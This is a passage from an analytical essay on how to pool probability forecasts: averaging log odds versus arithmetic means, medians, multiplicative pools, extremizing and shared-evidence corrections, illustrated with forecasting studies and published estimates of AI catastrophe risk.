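| Metaculus, 847 questions, more weight on recent forecasts | 0.122 | 0.116 | 0.121 |
| Metaculus, 330 more recent questions | 0.094 | 0.090 | 0.091 |
| *ForecastBench*, three language models | | 0.194 | 0.197 |

Seaver (1978), in *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals*, had ten groups of four people answer 100 general-knowledge questions with two possible answers each. Participants gave probabilities on their own and, for most of the questions, again after exchanging views with their group. The table converts Seaver's quadratic scores, on which higher is better, to Brier scores. Averaging log odds did slightly better than averaging probabilities before discussion and worse after it, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. Both methods beat the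 average individual, whose score of 0.253 before discussion was worse than answering 50% every time. Seaver concluded that a simple linear average with equal weights was good enough.

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, used more than 1,300 people's forecasts of 69 geopolitical events to test their rule, which averages log odds and then extremizes the result, moving it further from 50%. The rule beat several widely used alternatives. According to Sevilla, the plain average of log odds also did better than the arithmetic mean and the median in this study, but worse than some of the more complicated rules.

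Simon M, a forecaster who posts under that name, compared the two averages on 847 questions from Metaculus, a website where users forecast public events. Half of the questions had at least 78 forecasters. Averaging the log odds beat the arithmetic mean by 0.006 to 0.008 on the Brier score. On the logarithmic score, where lower is better, it scored 0.370 against the arithmetic mean's 0.392 when recent forecasts got more weight. The Brier result is more impressive, because the arithmetic mean has a mathematical guarantee under the Brier score. On the later set of 330 questions, the advantage fell to 0.004. Weighting recent forecasts more heavily improved the log-odds average's score by 0.014, about twice as much as switching from the arithmetic mean did.

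A third rule, the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves, did best of the simple rules in Simon M's test, with a Brier score of 0.114. It omits the rescaling that would make it a logarithmic pool, so it always pulls the "yes" probability down. This helped because Metaculus users had been giving "yes" too high a probability. When Sevilla swapped "yes" and "no" in the data, the rule did much worse. Sevilla first suggested the rule as a correction for biased groups, but withdrew the suggestion when a later test showed no advantage. A small lead in one dataset can come from a quirk of its forecasters.

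Other tests don't favour log odds. In *How and When to Listen to the Crowd*, Reeves and Pennock analysed a contest in which 2,231 players forecast American football games under a quadratic score. The arithmetic mean beat every other average they tried, including the geometric mean and averages of the odds, however many forecasts they combined. Averaging the odds seemed to work better only for a group of experts picked out in advance, though Reeves and Pennock give no scores for this result. The exception may matter for AI risk, since most of the published estimates come from people chosen for their expertise or their record.

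Results from language models are no more decisive. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark of AI forecasting, combined the forecasts of its three best models. Averaging the log odds scored 0.003 better than taking the median, but the margin of error on each score was about 0.024. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combined repeated forecasts by one AI system and found that averaging log odds did not consistently beat the arithmetic mean.

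The latter paper also describes a practical advantage of log odds. Its forecasting system recorded 50% when a run failed. If four runs give 95% and one fails, the arithmetic mean drops by nine percentage points and the log-odds mean by about four. The effect is far larger for rare events. If four sources give 0.1% and a fifth answers 50% out of ignorance, the arithmetic mean is 10%, a hundred times the informed sources' estimate, and the log-odds mean is 0.4%. Surveys about AI probably contain some uninformed answers of 50%.

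For most ordinary questions, the choice of rule makes little difference. Sevilla gives the example of four estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war, ranging from 0.39% to 2.21%. Their arithmetic mean is 1.1% and their log-odds mean is 0.84%. In Sevilla's simulations, the two rules usually differed by less than three percentage points when the individual forecasts were between 10% and 90%.

### Medians and trimmed means

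With an odd number of estimates, the median is the same whether the analyst ranks probabilities, odds or log odds, so there is no need to choose a scale. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest estimates and averages the rest. The table applies four rules to five invented estimates of AI risk (0.1%, 0.3%, 2%, 10% and 50%), then changes one of the extremes. The trimmed mean in the table drops the highest and lowest estimates.

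| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Mean of log odds | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 12.5% | 2.3% | 2% | 4.1% |
| Highest rises from 50% to 90% | 20.5% | 3.5% | 2% | 4.1% |
| Lowest falls from 0.1% to one in a million | 12.5% | 0.6% | 2% | 4.1% |

The arithmetic mean depends heavily on the most worried person's estimate, while the log-odds mean depends heavily on the most sceptical person's. The median and trimmed mean don't change if either person gives a more extreme estimate. Sevilla recommends the median when a group includes badly calibrated outliers that the analyst can't identify and remove. A milder remedy is to winsorize, which means replacing the most extreme estimates with less extreme ones, such as the 5th and 95th percentiles.

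Medians are much less stable when a group divides into two camps, as people often do over AI. Suppose that 11 members of a panel give 0.12% and 10 give 20%, the figures for the sceptical and worried groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration. The median is 0.12%. If one sceptic switched to 20%, the median would rise to 20%, while the arithmetic mean would rise only from 9.6% to 10.5% and the log-odds mean from 1.5% to 1.9%. The median of a divided panel therefore depends mostly on which camp the organisers recruited more of.

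The direct evidence for medians is also limited. They came second to log odds in the Metaculus tests, ahead of the arithmetic mean. *Predicting replicability* (2021), which studied forecasts of whether scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments, reports an average error of 0.412 for the median and 0.422 for the mean. But it measures absolute error, which isn't a proper scoring rule. Someone who believes an event has a 2% chance expects an absolute error of 0.039 by saying so, and 0.020 by answering zero. In the same study, rounding every forecast to 0 or 1 before averaging did better than the median or the mean. Because absolute error rewards rounding, it is no use for choosing how to pool small risks.

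All these averages can also fail when people have different information. Ord gives an example in which three players each get one of three cards (a jack, a queen and a king), and the highest card wins. Players A and B look at their own cards, and each gives player C a 50% chance of winning. These estimates show that neither A nor B has the king, so C must have it and is certain to win. But every mean, median or trimmed mean of the two estimates is still 50%. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) proves more generally that averages of this kind usually leave some of the forecasters' information unused.

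### Ord's decision objection

Ord, whose paper had supplied Bates's method, had earlier objected to Sevilla's advice on the grounds that a rule can score well on forecasting questions and still lead to bad decisions. Suppose one option is worth 10 for certain, and another is worth 500 with probability p and nothing otherwise. The second is better if p is above 2%. One expert puts p at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%.

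| Second expert's estimate | Rule | Pooled probability | Value of the risky option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Arithmetic mean | 5.05% | 25.25 |
| 0.1% | Mean of log odds | 1.04% | 5.2 |
| One in a billion | Arithmetic mean | 5.0% | 25 |
| One in a billion | Mean of log odds | 0.001% | 0.005 |

The arithmetic mean favours the risky option in both cases, and the log odds favour the safe one. With the estimate of one in a billion, the log odds would favour the safe option even if the prize were a thousand times larger. Ord finds this absurd because one of the two experts thinks there is a 10% chance of winning an enormous prize.

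One reader replied that competent forecasters would almost never disagree this much. The reader argued that a well-calibrated forecaster who gave one in a billion must have very strong evidence, and everyone else should defer to it. Ord answered that scientists do state such numbers, because they calculate a probability from a model and report it without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. So they disagree about where very low estimates come from. Such an estimate deserves the influence that log odds give it only if it reflects strong evidence, rather than just a model's output.

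Sevilla replied that a person's probability for an event should not depend on how they plan to use it. That much is correct, because the size of the prize is not evidence about whether p is 5% or 1%. If events of this kind happen 1% of the time when experts disagree in this way, the safe option is the better choice, however strange it feels. Ord's example shows how much depends on getting the pooled probability right, but not which pooling rule does so.

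Ord also gave a case where the arithmetic mean misleads. Suppose two experts put the yearly chance that an institution will fail at 10% and 0.1%, and a decision depends on how long it will last. Using the arithmetic mean of 5.05% for every year gives an expected life of about 20 years. But if one expert is right, with equal odds for each, the expected life is the average of 10 and 1,000 years, or 505 years. This corresponds to a constant yearly risk of 0.2%, the harmonic mean of the two estimates. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) compares the harmonic mean with other rules on language models' forecasts.

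The arithmetic mean still gives the right chance of failure in the first year, 5.05%, but it shouldn't be treated as a constant hazard when the experts disagree about the hazard. Ord proposes working out the consequences under each expert's estimate and averaging only at the end. For AI risk, this would mean keeping the estimates separate until the decision is clear. A funder choosing between a project with benefits over one year and another with benefits over fifty may need a different summary of the same two forecasts for each project.

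### Can ordinary questions test very low probabilities?

The tests so far provide little evidence about which average suits estimates such as 10% and 0.1%. Simon M's calculation placed every forecast at a whole percentage from 1% to 99%, so none was as low as 0.1%. Most of the questions also had probabilities that were far from extreme. Averaging log-odds gave a Brier score of 0.116, which is what a well-calibrated forecaster would average on events with a probability of about 13%. On events with a probability of 1%, that forecaster would average about 0.01.

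The Brier score also makes errors at low probabilities look small. If the right answer is 5.05% and a rule gives 1.04%, the rule is too low by a factor of almost five, but the average penalty is 0.0016. That is about a quarter of the smaller gap between the two rules on the 847 Metaculus questions. A rule could do badly on every rare event and still score best overall by doing well on questions near 30%.

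A better test would use only questions on which forecasters disagree widely about an unlikely event. If one source gave 10% and another gave 0.1% on each of a set of unrelated questions, about 5% of the events should happen if the arithmetic mean is right, and about 1% if averaging the log odds is right. A likelihood calculation shows that, if the arithmetic mean is right, the results of around 75 questions would on average favour it by 20 to 1. If averaging the log odds is right, it would take around 120 questions to favour that method by the same ratio. For estimates of 1% and 0.001%, the numbers rise to about 330 and 780. Forecasting platforms could collect such questions, but they would have to let people enter probabilities well below 1%.

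Showing that the result applies to AI would be harder. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that skill at forecasting geopolitical events doesn't carry over to human extinction, which is much less like anything in the past. The same doubt applies to pooling rules, since the best rule depends on why people disagree. On an ordinary question, the person who gives 0.1% may have read a rule or a schedule that the others missed, and averaging log odds rightly gives that estimate a lot of influence. If a sceptic about AI gives 0.1% because of a general view that technology rarely causes disasters, the low number doesn't carry the same kind of information.

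## Shared evidence and double counting in theory

Suppose two experts both give an event a probability of 1/2, then learn something about it and both report 2/3. The correct combined probability could be 2/3, 3/4 or 4/5, depending on what the experts learned, but every kind of average of the two reports is 2/3.

### Two reports of 2/3

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives an example in which experts forecast whether a coin of unknown bias will land heads tomorrow. The coin's chance of landing heads, b, is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1. Before anyone tosses it, the probability of heads is the average value of b, which is 1/2. The probability of heads on one toss today and again tomorrow is the average value of b², which is 1/3. For someone who has seen one head, the probability of heads tomorrow is therefore 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3.

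If both experts saw the same toss, the second report adds nothing, and the combined probability is still 2/3. If they saw two different tosses that both landed heads, the combined probability is the chance of three heads in a row divided by the chance of two heads in a row. The first is the average of b³, or 1/4, and the second is 1/3, so the result is 3/4.

In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) describe a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks one at random, and experts forecast whether it is the two-headed coin. A head is twice as probable with that coin as with the fair one, so seeing a head raises the odds from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 2/3. If two experts each saw a head on separate tosses, their combined evidence raises the odds to 4:1, a probability of 4/5.

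The answers differ (3/4 and 4/5) because only in the basket example are the tosses independent given the outcome. Someone who already knew which coin had been drawn from the basket would learn nothing about one toss from the other. With the coin of unknown bias, someone who knew it would land heads tomorrow would still be unsure of its bias, so each toss would be evidence about the other. For that coin, the first head doubles the odds of heads tomorrow, but the second multiplies them by only 1.5. The difference grows with more experts. If ten experts each saw heads on a separate toss, the odds would be 11 to 1 (92%) for the coin of unknown bias and 1,024 to 1 (99.9%) for the coin from the basket.

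### The multiplicative pool

The multiplicative pool adds up the sources' evidence as if it were all independent given the outcome:

pooled odds = prior odds × (odds₁ / prior odds) × … × (oddsₙ / prior odds)

Each ratio in brackets is the factor by which a source's evidence changed the odds. By Bayes' rule, this factor equals the likelihood ratio of that evidence, and the likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply. In log odds, the multiplicative pool adds the sources' shifts away from the prior, while the logarithmic pool averages them. For the coin from the basket, the formula gives 1 × 2 × 2, or odds of 4 to 1.

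Dietrich (2008), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, points out that this rule can combine people's evidence without anyone having to describe it. A juror may be unable to explain what seemed suspicious about a defendant's smile, but can still report a probability from before and after seeing it. The earlier probability is essential. Here is what the multiplicative pool makes of one estimate of 10% and another of 0.1%, depending on the prior that the two sources shared:

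| Common prior | Multiplicative pool of 10% and 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.01% |

If the prior was 0.1%, the sceptical source has found no evidence either way, so the combined probability is the other source's 10%. If the prior was 50%, both sources have found strong evidence against the event, and the combined probability is lower than either estimate. With the sources' final estimates fixed, a higher prior lowers the result because it implies that their evidence was less favourable to the event. Multiplying the two sources' odds together assumes a prior of 50%, which few people would choose for an AI catastrophe.

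People may also start from different priors because they interpret the same background information differently. In that case, Dietrich recommends taking the logarithmic pool of the priors and multiplying its odds by each person's ratio. Suppose one expert's evidence raised their estimate from 10% to 20%, and another's raised theirs from 0.1% to 0.3%. The logarithmic pool of the priors is 1.04%. The evidence multiplied the first expert's odds by 2.25 and the second's by about 3, so the combined probability is 6.7%. Pooling the final estimates logarithmically would give only 2.7%, because it averages the two pieces of evidence instead of adding them.

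Dietrich and List recommend the multiplicative pool when people's information is private and the logarithmic pool when it is shared. They argue that, when information is private, the pooled probabilities should be the same whether one person learns something before the pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. They prove that only multiplicative pools meet this condition.

An equal-weight logarithmic pool fails the condition. Suppose two people both start at 50%, and one finds evidence that doubles the odds. If that person updates before the group pools, the pooled estimate is 59%. If the group pools first and then learns of the evidence, the estimate is 67%. Pooling after the update halves the strength of the evidence because the other person hadn't seen it.

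Using the multiplicative pool on shared evidence causes the opposite problem, double counting. Suppose five people start from a prior of 0.5%, read the same report and all arrive at 2%. The right combined figure is 2%, but the pool gives 85% because it counts the same report five times. Double counting can also make a risk look far too small. If the report had lowered everyone's estimate to 0.1%, the pool would give about 1 in 600,000.

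### Evidence that only some people share

Most groups fall between these two extremes. For two people, the formula still works if the "prior" is the probability based on everything they both know. Suppose both start at 0.5%, read a report that raises both estimates to 1%, and then each find separate evidence that raises their own estimate to 2%. Using 1% as the prior gives a combined probability of 4.0%. Using the original 0.5% would count the report twice and give 7.7%.

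With three or more people, some may share evidence that others lack. Dietrich describes a jury in which juror A heard one witness, juror B heard another, and juror C heard both. Each juror also noticed something that the other two missed. Suppose the prior is 1/2 and each of these five pieces of evidence independently doubles the odds of guilt. Jurors A and B then have odds of 4 to 1, and juror C has odds of 8 to 1. The multiplicative pool gives 4 × 4 × 8, or 128 to 1, although five doublings should give only 32 to 1. The pool counts each witness twice, so dividing by two for each witness corrects the error.

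In Dietrich's general solution, each subgroup with evidence of its own agrees on a probability based only on what all its members know. A step-by-step calculation then removes the repeated evidence. On a climate panel where the only such subgroups were the physicists, the biologists and the meteorologists, this would take one probability from each subgroup and one from the whole panel, in addition to the individual ones. But in the worst case, a group of ten would need 1,023 probabilities. People would also have to work out what evidence they have in common, and by then they might find it easier to share all their evidence.

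### Extremizing

A forecaster who can't trace the overlap in detail can average the estimates and then extremize the result. In log odds, this means multiplying the average's distance from some starting point by a factor greater than one. A factor of one leaves the average unchanged, which is right if the sources share all their evidence. A factor equal to the number of sources gives the multiplicative pool if the starting point is their common prior.

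Many studies extremize away from 50%. This makes sense if the prior was close to 50%, but it can move an estimate of a rare event in the wrong direction. The table shows the results of extremizing a pooled estimate of 2% by a factor of 1.5 from four different starting points.

| Starting point | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.0% |
| 2% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 0.87% |
| 50% | 0.29% |

If the experts began at 0.5% and their evidence raised their estimates to 2%, combining more of that evidence should raise the probability further. Extremizing away from 50% instead lowers it to about 0.3%. Extremizing an estimate of AI risk therefore requires choosing a prior, which brings back the disputes over reference classes.

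Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar explain why the right amount of extremizing falls as overlap rises. In their model, many small pieces of information count for or against an event, which happens if their total is positive. The prior probability of the event is 50%. Each forecaster sees the sum of some of the pieces and gives the correct probability based on that sum.

The table applies their formula to two forecasters who have each seen 30% of the pool and both report 2/3. The overlap is the share of one forecaster's information that the other also has.

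| Overlap | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| 0% | 87% |
| 25% | 79% |
| 50% | 73% |
| 75% | 69% |
| 100% | 67% |

With no overlap, the answer is higher than the 4/5 in the basket example. A second forecaster with separate information adds to the evidence in favour and also leaves less unseen evidence in the pool that could reverse the balance. If each forecaster had seen a different half of the pool, together they would know the outcome for certain. The multiplicative pool is therefore not always an upper limit, even when all the sources' evidence points the same way.

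Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar tested the model on 44 superforecasters' answers to 123 questions about world events. For each question, they estimated the overlap from the forecasts alone, assuming that people with similar information tend to give similar answers. The model's Brier score was 0.123, compared with 0.128 for averaging log odds and 0.132 for averaging probabilities. The gain is modest, and the method can overestimate overlap when people reach similar answers from separate evidence. Satopää and colleagues add that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremizing, which they attribute partly to how much information team members share.

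The best factor also varies a great deal in practice. Satopää and colleagues found best factors between 1.16 and 3.92 in their test on geopolitical questions. For a pooled estimate of 2% and a prior of 0.5%, the lower factor gives 2.5% and the higher one gives 55%.

An analyst who chooses such a factor after seeing the outcomes may overfit it to quirks of those questions. Satopää and colleagues describe their rule as robust against this because it has only one adjustable number. That is a reasonable defence for similar questions and a similar group of forecasters, but it doesn't justify using the same factor for AI risk, where the forecasters may share much more or much less of their evidence.

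Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, derive a factor from theory instead. They look for the rule with the best worst-case performance across the ways the experts' information could overlap. Their main assumption is that each additional expert's information adds less value, which rules out cases like Ord's card game, where two players' clues are decisive only together. The factor is about 1.29 for two experts and 1.62 for ten, and it approaches the square root of three, or about 1.73, as the number of experts grows.

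Neyman and Roughgarden also show how much knowing the prior helps. They consider how much someone with all the experts' information could improve on the prior, and calculate what share of that improvement a rule guarantees. For five experts, averaging guarantees 34%, and no rule that ignores the prior can guarantee more than 36%. Extremizing away from a known prior guarantees 41%. These results are for squared error when averaging estimates of a quantity, so applying the extremizing factor to log odds goes beyond what they prove.

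The factor does work well on log odds in one large set of forecasts. On 899 resolved Metaculus questions, averaging log odds gave a Brier score of 0.116. Extremizing from 50% with the theoretical factor lowered it to 0.111, and a constant factor of 1.55, chosen to fit the same questions, did no better. This is some evidence that the benefit of extremizing isn't just overfitting. Extremizing from 36%, the share of the questions that resolved "yes", lowered the score to 0.106, although forecasters could not have known the exact share in advance. Few of these questions concerned events as unlikely as an AI catastrophe.

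### The effective number of sources

A fully Bayesian forecaster would treat the sources' estimates as data and ask how probable that set of estimates would be if the event were going to happen, and if it weren't. This handles every kind of overlap, but Dietrich and List object that it requires a very detailed model of the sources, and that it is unclear where such a model would come from.

Assuming normally distributed errors makes the problem manageable. Winkler (1981) developed such a model in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* and found that the combined estimate is quite sensitive to the dependence between sources. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

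The simplest case has n equally accurate sources, with the same correlation r between the errors of every pair. If each source's error has variance v, the variance of their average is v × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For m independent sources it would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

At a correlation of r = 0.6, ten sources count as 10/6.4, or about 1.6, independent ones. As the number of sources grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so at this correlation it always stays below 1.7.

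Neyman proves a result for yes-or-no events that leads to the same formula. If each expert receives a normally distributed signal whose mean depends on the outcome, the ideal pool is a weighted sum of the experts' shifts in log odds. When the signals are equally informative and equally correlated, this amounts to extremizing the average shift by the factor m. The relevant correlation is between the signals for a given outcome. Two good forecasters' estimates will usually be correlated across many questions because both tend to be right, so using that correlation would overstate how much evidence they share.

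The formula works well for the coin of unknown bias, although tosses aren't normally distributed. Given tomorrow's result, the correlation between the two experts' tosses is 0.25. The two sources then count as 1.6 independent ones, and extremizing 2/3 by that factor gives 75.2%, compared with the exact answer of 75%.

The next table gives the effective number of sources at several correlations. Its last column shows the result of combining ten estimates of 2% that all started from a prior of 0.5%.

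| Correlation | Two sources | Ten sources | Upper limit | Ten estimates of 2% combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | None | 99.98% |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 | 89% |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 18% |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 4.3% |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2% |

When ten sources each estimate 2%, the combined probability falls from near certainty to about 4% as the assumed correlation between them rises from 0.1 to 0.6. The linear and logarithmic pools would give the same result for these estimates, so the assumed correlation matters far more here than the choice between those two averages. High correlations are easier to handle because the combined probability stays close to the sources' estimates.

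Using the same correlation for every pair can also be misleading. Suppose nine of the ten people read one report, and the tenth found independent evidence. The effective number of sources is two, but putting the average correlation across all pairs, 0.8, into the formula gives only 1.2. The forecaster should count the report once and the tenth person's evidence once, giving the tenth person as much weight as the other nine combined.

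### Private evidence that averaging leaves out

An equal-weight average would give the tenth person only a tenth of the weight. If everyone started at 0.5% and arrived at 2%, any average of their estimates would be 2%, but the two pieces of evidence together support 7.7%. A forecaster who averages to avoid double counting can therefore give too little weight to evidence that only one person has.

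Researchers disagree about whether averaging also gives too much weight to shared evidence. It does when people estimate something like a coin's bias. Suppose ten people all watch the same 100 tosses, which include 30 heads. Each then watches another 100 tosses alone, seeing 50 heads on average. With no prior, their ten estimates average 40%, but the full set of 1,100 tosses includes 530 heads, or about 48%. The shared tosses are only an eleventh of the evidence, but they get half the weight in the average because everyone uses them.

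*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* considers a different case, in which separate pieces of information add up to the outcome, as regional sales add up to a company's total sales. If everyone knows one region's sales and each person also knows those of one other region, the average of their forecasts includes the shared region's full effect but only a fraction of each private region's. The average therefore gives shared information the right weight and private information too little. In both cases, averaging gives private evidence too little weight compared with shared evidence.

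Palley and Soll proposed a way to correct for this double counting without asking people to describe their evidence. Each person gives an estimate and also predicts the average of the other people's estimates. Everyone knows that the others have the shared evidence but can only guess at their private evidence, so the predictions rely more heavily on shared evidence than the estimates do. In its simplest form, the method moves the average estimate further from the average prediction, by the distance between the two.

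In the example with ten people, each person knows that the shared tosses produced 30% heads and expects the others' private tosses to match their own estimate, which is 40% on average. So, on average, they predict that the others' estimates will be halfway between 30% and 40%, or 35%. The actual average estimate is five points higher, so the method adds five points to that average and gives 45%. This is much closer than the original average to the 48% that the full set of tosses supports. Calculating the larger adjustment needed to reach 48% requires knowing how much of the evidence people share.

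The method can also distinguish some of the cases that could produce the two reports of 2/3. If the experts know they saw the same toss, each predicts that the other will say 2/3, and the method leaves the average unchanged. If they know they saw different tosses of the coin of unknown bias, each thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other saw heads and will say 2/3, and a 1/3 chance that the other saw tails and will say 1/3. Each therefore predicts 5/9 on average, and the method raises the combined probability to 7/9 (78%), slightly above the correct 75%.

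For separate tosses of the coin from the basket, the predictions are also 5/9, because each expert thinks there is a 5/6 chance that the other saw heads and will say 2/3, and a 1/6 chance that the other saw tails and will say zero. The method again gives 78%, this time slightly below the correct 80%. The method can detect that the experts have separate evidence, but not whether that evidence is independent given the outcome. It also requires the experts to have a reasonable idea of what the others know. If both had seen the same toss but each believed the other had seen a different one, they would both predict 5/9, and the method would count a single toss as more evidence than it is.

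## Shared evidence among actual AI risk estimates

Nobody has measured how much evidence the main AI risk estimates share. But survey materials, follow-up comments and benchmark data show several cases in which one figure influenced many forecasters, or one group's forecast influenced another's.

### Common inputs

In LEAP's question about work, a single figure may have affected the whole panel's forecasts. LEAP asked experts what share of US work hours generative AI would assist by 2030, and the median answer was 18%. Murphy and colleagues report that the survey showed every respondent a baseline of 2%, taken from an early version of a working paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and the LEAP team now uses the midpoint, 4.1%. If the experts had assumed the share would grow ninefold, the new baseline would have led them to 37%. If they had estimated the 2030 level directly,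 the change in baseline would have made no difference. In the first case, adding more experts would not have reduced the error, because they would all have started from the same figure.

Threat models can spread in the same way. The superforecasters who put the risk at 1% and the respondents to Bates's survey worked from versions of Carlsmith's six premises. One participant in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament recalled that about an eighth of their group copied Carlsmith's steps and put in their own numbers. If the premises omit an important route to catastrophe, all these estimates probably omit it too.

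People who share a structure can still disagree. The superforecasters' six probabilities multiply to a twenty-fifth of Carlsmith's total. But the shared structure may affect individual answers. The superforecasters gave 80% to Carlsmith's premise that advanced, planning systems would be possible and affordable by 2070, but in another part of the same project they gave 40% to AGI by that date. Because the two definitions differ, the wording of the premise explains at most part of the gap.

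Forecasters also rely on the same few capability trends. Cotra and the AI Futures Project both use METR's time horizons, and AIRO links its conditional forecasts to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by the end of the year, and AI then solved one. A single surprise of this size is weak evidence, but errors in the same direction every year suggest a shared mistake, which averaging the forecasts can't remove. However, Cotra overestimated progress on most of the 2025 benchmarks, and Alexander notes that some experts don't think there is a problem.

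Forecasts of AI capabilities are therefore probably strongly dependent on one another. Estimates of what a capable system would do should be less so, because capability trends provide little evidence about that. Recruiting forecasters from different professions may not reduce the dependence much. Murphy and colleagues found few significant differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts, although these groups could have agreed without having read the same things.

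### Anchoring in the 2022 tournament

Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number one has just seen. The 169 participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament received background material on AI risk that included seven earlier forecasts and survey results. Four of them were 5%, and the others were 10%, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 3%, close to the most common figure on the list, and one critic doubted that this was a coincidence. Another participant, who had given 22%, suspected that many people treated estimates of about 10% as the most pessimistic respectable view and hesitated to go higher.

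The critic's best evidence comes from a survey of the public. When respondents were asked for a percentage, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5%. When respondents were asked for odds and given examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Because the answer format also changed, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the examples. Experts who spent months on the tournament may also be less suggestible than people answering a quick survey.

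The superforecasters received the same list and gave a median of 0.38%, about a thirteenth of 5%. The critic suggested that superforecasters are better at resisting anchors, but with that exception the anchoring theory would fit almost any result. Alternatively, the experts may have resembled the people who made the earlier estimates. Among the experts, 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The estimates would then still be dependent, but because of recruitment and shared reading rather than the list.

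An experiment could separate these explanations. Organisers could collect everyone's estimate before they read anything, then randomly assign them to groups. One group would see a truthful list of the 5% forecasts, and another a truthful list of the lowest published ones. If the two groups' estimates then diverged, the choice of list would have affected the results. A third group could see a small number unrelated to AI. People who move towards a published forecast may be sensibly learning from it, but they would have no good reason to move towards an irrelevant number.

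Until someone runs such a test, we can reasonably assume moderate anchoring among the experts and less among the superforecasters. Even moderate anchoring gives the forecasts on the tournament's list more weight than intended when an analyst pools them with the tournament's results. Suppose a participant's own reasoning leads to 0.5%, but they move halfway towards a listed forecast of 5% in log odds and report 1.6%. An equal-weight logarithmic pool of this report and the original 5% gives 2.8%. The 5% source then has three-quarters of the weight, although the analyst meant to give it half.

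### Carlsmith and the superforecasters

After learning the superforecasters' numbers from their review, Carlsmith wrote that he had moved somewhat in their direction, but not heavily. Their written arguments had not persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on such long-range questions. In his earlier estimate, he had also already made some allowance for the views of the many thoughtful people who considered the risk lower than he did.

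Pooling Carlsmith's later view with the superforecasters' 1% would therefore count their opinion twice. He did not publish a new number in that response, but an example shows the likely size of the effect. If he had started at 10% and moved a fifth of the way towards 1% in log odds, his new estimate would be 6.4%. An equal-weight logarithmic pool of 6.4% and 1% gives 2.6%, whereas pooling 10% with 1% gives 3.2%. The superforecasters would effectively have 60% of the weight instead of 50%. This dependence is well documented but fairly weak, and an analyst can avoid it by using the estimate Carlsmith gave before he saw theirs.

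The superforecasters' 1% also depends partly on Carlsmith's argument, because they gave their estimates as reviewers of his report. Using earlier numbers can't remove this dependence.

### Scoring by agreement

Organisers can't reward forecasters for being right about 2100 until 2100, so the tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. This method rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends it for use with top forecasters. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) include measures of this kind in a review of ways to identify skilled forecasters when questions may take years to resolve.

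The hope is that forecasters who expect the others to research a question carefully will do the same, because the truth is the most natural answer for them to agree on. But they could also agree on a different answer. If everybody expects the median to be 5%, perhaps because they have all seen 5% in the background material, each of them gets the best score by predicting 5%, whatever they believe about AI. The danger is greatest if organisers publish these predictions as the forecasters' own opinions, and much smaller if they ask for predictions and opinions separately.

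The tournament's results suggest that participants weren't just reporting the number they expected from the group. The superforecasters in the top fifth for predicting others' forecasts gave a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. Reciprocal scoring therefore probably created only weak dependence here. However, an analyst who gives the top scorers extra weight is rewarding them for predicting other people's opinions.

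The 23% figure for rapid progress, which LEAP's report first presented as a probability and later corrected, came from a related kind of question. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, distinguishes three questions that the survey and the report had run together:

1. How likely is rapid progress?
2. How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer?
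3. What share of the panel will answer "rapid"?

The main text reported the first question, a footnote described the second, and the survey asked the third. In titotal's example, someone thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and that the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. Their answer to the second question should be 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

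The best answer to the third question also depends on how the organisers score it. Suppose the same person expects 90% of panellists to answer "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% otherwise. Under squared error, which LEAP used, their best answer is the average share, 36%. Under absolute error, it would be the median share, 20%. If they misread the question as the first one, they would answer 23%. One superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread it, and others may have too.

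Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, defended asking about the panel because researchers can later check the answers, and because a stubborn person can still usefully predict what their peers will say. He also said the problem had no large effect on the report's findings, which is fair because it concerns only one question out of 18. titotal points out that someone who gives rapid progress a 50% chance and considers the panel reliable could give the same answer as someone who thinks the panel will answer at random. titotal recommends asking for both the person's own probability and their prediction about the panel, which would distinguish these two people. The error doesn't affect LEAP's 2% estimate for a catastrophe by 2050, because that question asked about the catastrophe itself.

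### Why four language models are not four sources

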